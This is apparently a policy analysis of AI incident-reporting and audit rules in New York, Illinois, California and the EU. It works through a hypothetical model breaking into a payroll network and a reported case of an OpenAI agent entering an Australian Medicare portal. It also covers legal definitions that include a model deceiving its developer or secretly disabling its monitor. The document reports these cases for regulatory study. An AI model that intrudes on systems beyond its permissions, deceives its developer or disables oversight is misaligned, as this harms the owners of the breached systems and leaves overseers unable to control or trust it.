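From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. It could be unclear whether a joint business group, like the one between Accenture and Anthropic, counts as a financial interest.

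The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

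The audit checks whether the developer's framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries comply with the rules. Those rules let the developer set its own risk thresholds, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the Act. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report on Heron's developer could appear in late 2028 or later.

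Even so, the audit would give the public an outsider's opinion on whether the company's published account of its safety work is accurate, which no other American rule provides. For a model used only in-house, the auditor could check the assessments behind the quarterly summaries, which state officials can't do from the summaries alone.

### A breach discovered on 1 March

Suppose on 1 March 2027, while only staff can use Heron, the security team discovers that the model has broken into a payroll company's network and copied its records. If this meets every law's definition of a reportable incident, the developer must tell New York's office by 4 March, 72 hours after the discovery. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the report goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must tell the AI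 Office by 6 March. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. If the breach creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Pozza, Scott and White call the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The event that starts the clock matters as much as the number of hours. In California it is "discovering the critical safety incident", which a developer could argue happens only once it has confirmed the facts. In New York the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses reasonable belief alone. A developer that spent two weeks confirming an incident would miss the deadlines in New York and Illinois but might still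 be on time in California.

The first reports to the states are short, giving the date, a plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The states' reporting systems also include a way to note whether the incident involved internal use. The Code requires more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's involvement, the corrective steps and the root cause. It must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. If Heron's developer resolved the incident on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June.

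It is debatable whether the Code's deadline applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Heron's developer has a weak excuse for waiting, because the Code covers a model's whole life and the Munich company will get access three months later. A company with no plans to offer its model in Europe could argue that it has no duty to report at all.

### Which incidents fall outside some of the laws

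Heron's breach would probably not be reportable in any of the three states. Their laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which on the natural reading means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury or damage, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

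Copying a payroll company's records injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion. So unless Heron also deceived its developer, the three state deadlines do not start, and the AI Office is the only regulator likely to hear about the breach under these rules.

| Incident | Reportable to the three states? | Reportable under the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| A spy steals the weights; nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
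| The model breaks into a company and copies its data | Only if it also deceived its developer and showed greater catastrophic risk | Yes, within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| A customer uses the model's help to poison and kill three people | Probably not, because the toll is too low and nobody lost control of the model | Yes, within 10 days |
| The model secretly disables its monitor during office work, and staff catch it in time | Yes, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not, because no harm followed |
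| The model does the same in a test designed to tempt it | No | Probably not |

The theft of weights is the most surprising omission from the state laws. A foreign intelligence service could copy the most capable model in the world, and the developer would owe California no report unless someone was injured. The same bill's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or damage to property. That definition affects only which employees the law protects and does not expand what the company must report.

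The Code has the opposite weakness. It covers many more kinds of harm but usually requires no incident report for a near miss. A near miss could still lead the developer to review its framework or update the Model Report if it suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. ALLAI notes that the reporting deadline is as short as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. But the law firm Latham & Watkins criticised the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so a signatory that considers a breach minor can decide that no deadline applies.

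None of these rules requires the developer to tell the payroll company. The reports go to government offices, and the state offices may pass them to other agencies. Data protection law may require a notice if the stolen records contain personal information, whether or not an AI model stole them.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what difference these rules might make. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, perhaps because it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models.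 The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names during an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent did create a small test file on the server and read it back.

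OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after that record. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts, released by the government in November, which show that OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The government informed the Prime Minister's office and its own AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

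If all the rules had applied, and OpenAI had learned of the breach on 12 August, the 72-hour deadlines would have fallen on 15 August, the Code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, all well before 10 September. But the breach would probably have met none of the state definitions, because nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and nothing made public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Only California's law was in force at the time. The Code's five-day rule is the closest fit, though OpenAI could have argued that reading aggregate statistics was not a serious breach, or that the EU's rules did not cover a research model it used only in-house.

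Even a timely report would have gone to authorities in New York, Illinois, California or the EU, not to the Australian government. New York's office could have passed it to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government. No rule would have required the office to do so, or required OpenAI to contact the agency whose server its agent had entered.

The longest delay was the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's record of it. The rules couldn't have shortened that either, because every deadline starts when the developer learns something. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

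OpenAI said it spent the other 29 days validating and investigating the facts. New York's reasonable-belief test does address that reason, because it requires a developer to report while it is still checking and lets it amend the report later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also said it was better to tell people even with partial information. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. To address the failures in this case, such a law would have to cover breaches that injure nobody and require notice to the victim through a channel that someone checks every hour.

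### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that fails to report an incident, or to publish or send a required document, faces the same civil penalties as one that breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for those penalties. In New York and Illinois, the regulator can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, after a hearing.

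If Heron's developer missed the incident deadline in all three states, and each state treated this as a single first violation, it would face penalties of at most $1 million per state, or $3 million in total. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. Under the AI Act, the same company could be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million. The Code is voluntary, so the AI Office would have to base a fine on the Act's own duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

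With penalties this small, the state laws depend heavily on employees reporting problems. California already protects those who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Illinois will do the same from January 2027. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, update them every month on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that Heron is reading files it shouldn't would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

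### Voluntary disclosure, filings and enforcement

Much of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from developers' own announcements. No state law required OpenAI to announce Astra's possible Critical capability almost four weeks before release, or to describe the misconduct of its long-running research model. When Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview, however, California's law already required a public report because the model was going to partners.

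OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide that its agents were involved in security incidents affecting them. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. The state laws require far less. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents of its own involving Australian government websites. Outsiders cannot reliably compare the two statements, because each company decides how far back to search and what counts as an incident, and a company that searches more thoroughly will seem to have a worse record.

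The mandatory reports will add little to public knowledge at first. California has received confidential filings under SB 53 since 2026, and its first yearly report on critical safety incidents, with anonymised and combined information, is due from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. An incident in March 2027 would therefore not appear in a public state report until 2028, and readers could not tell which developer it involved. New York may tighten its rules sooner, since its office can consider requiring more information after an incident.

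Enforcement has barely begun. The duties in New York and Illinois do not start until January, and the AI Office has so far asked for information without fining anyone. The most prominent state case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If the state relies on SB 53's reporting duty for any of the 80 incidents it alleges, it will have to show that someone was injured, that the damage was catastrophic, or that a model deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Calling an incident a "loss of control" is not enough to trigger the duty.
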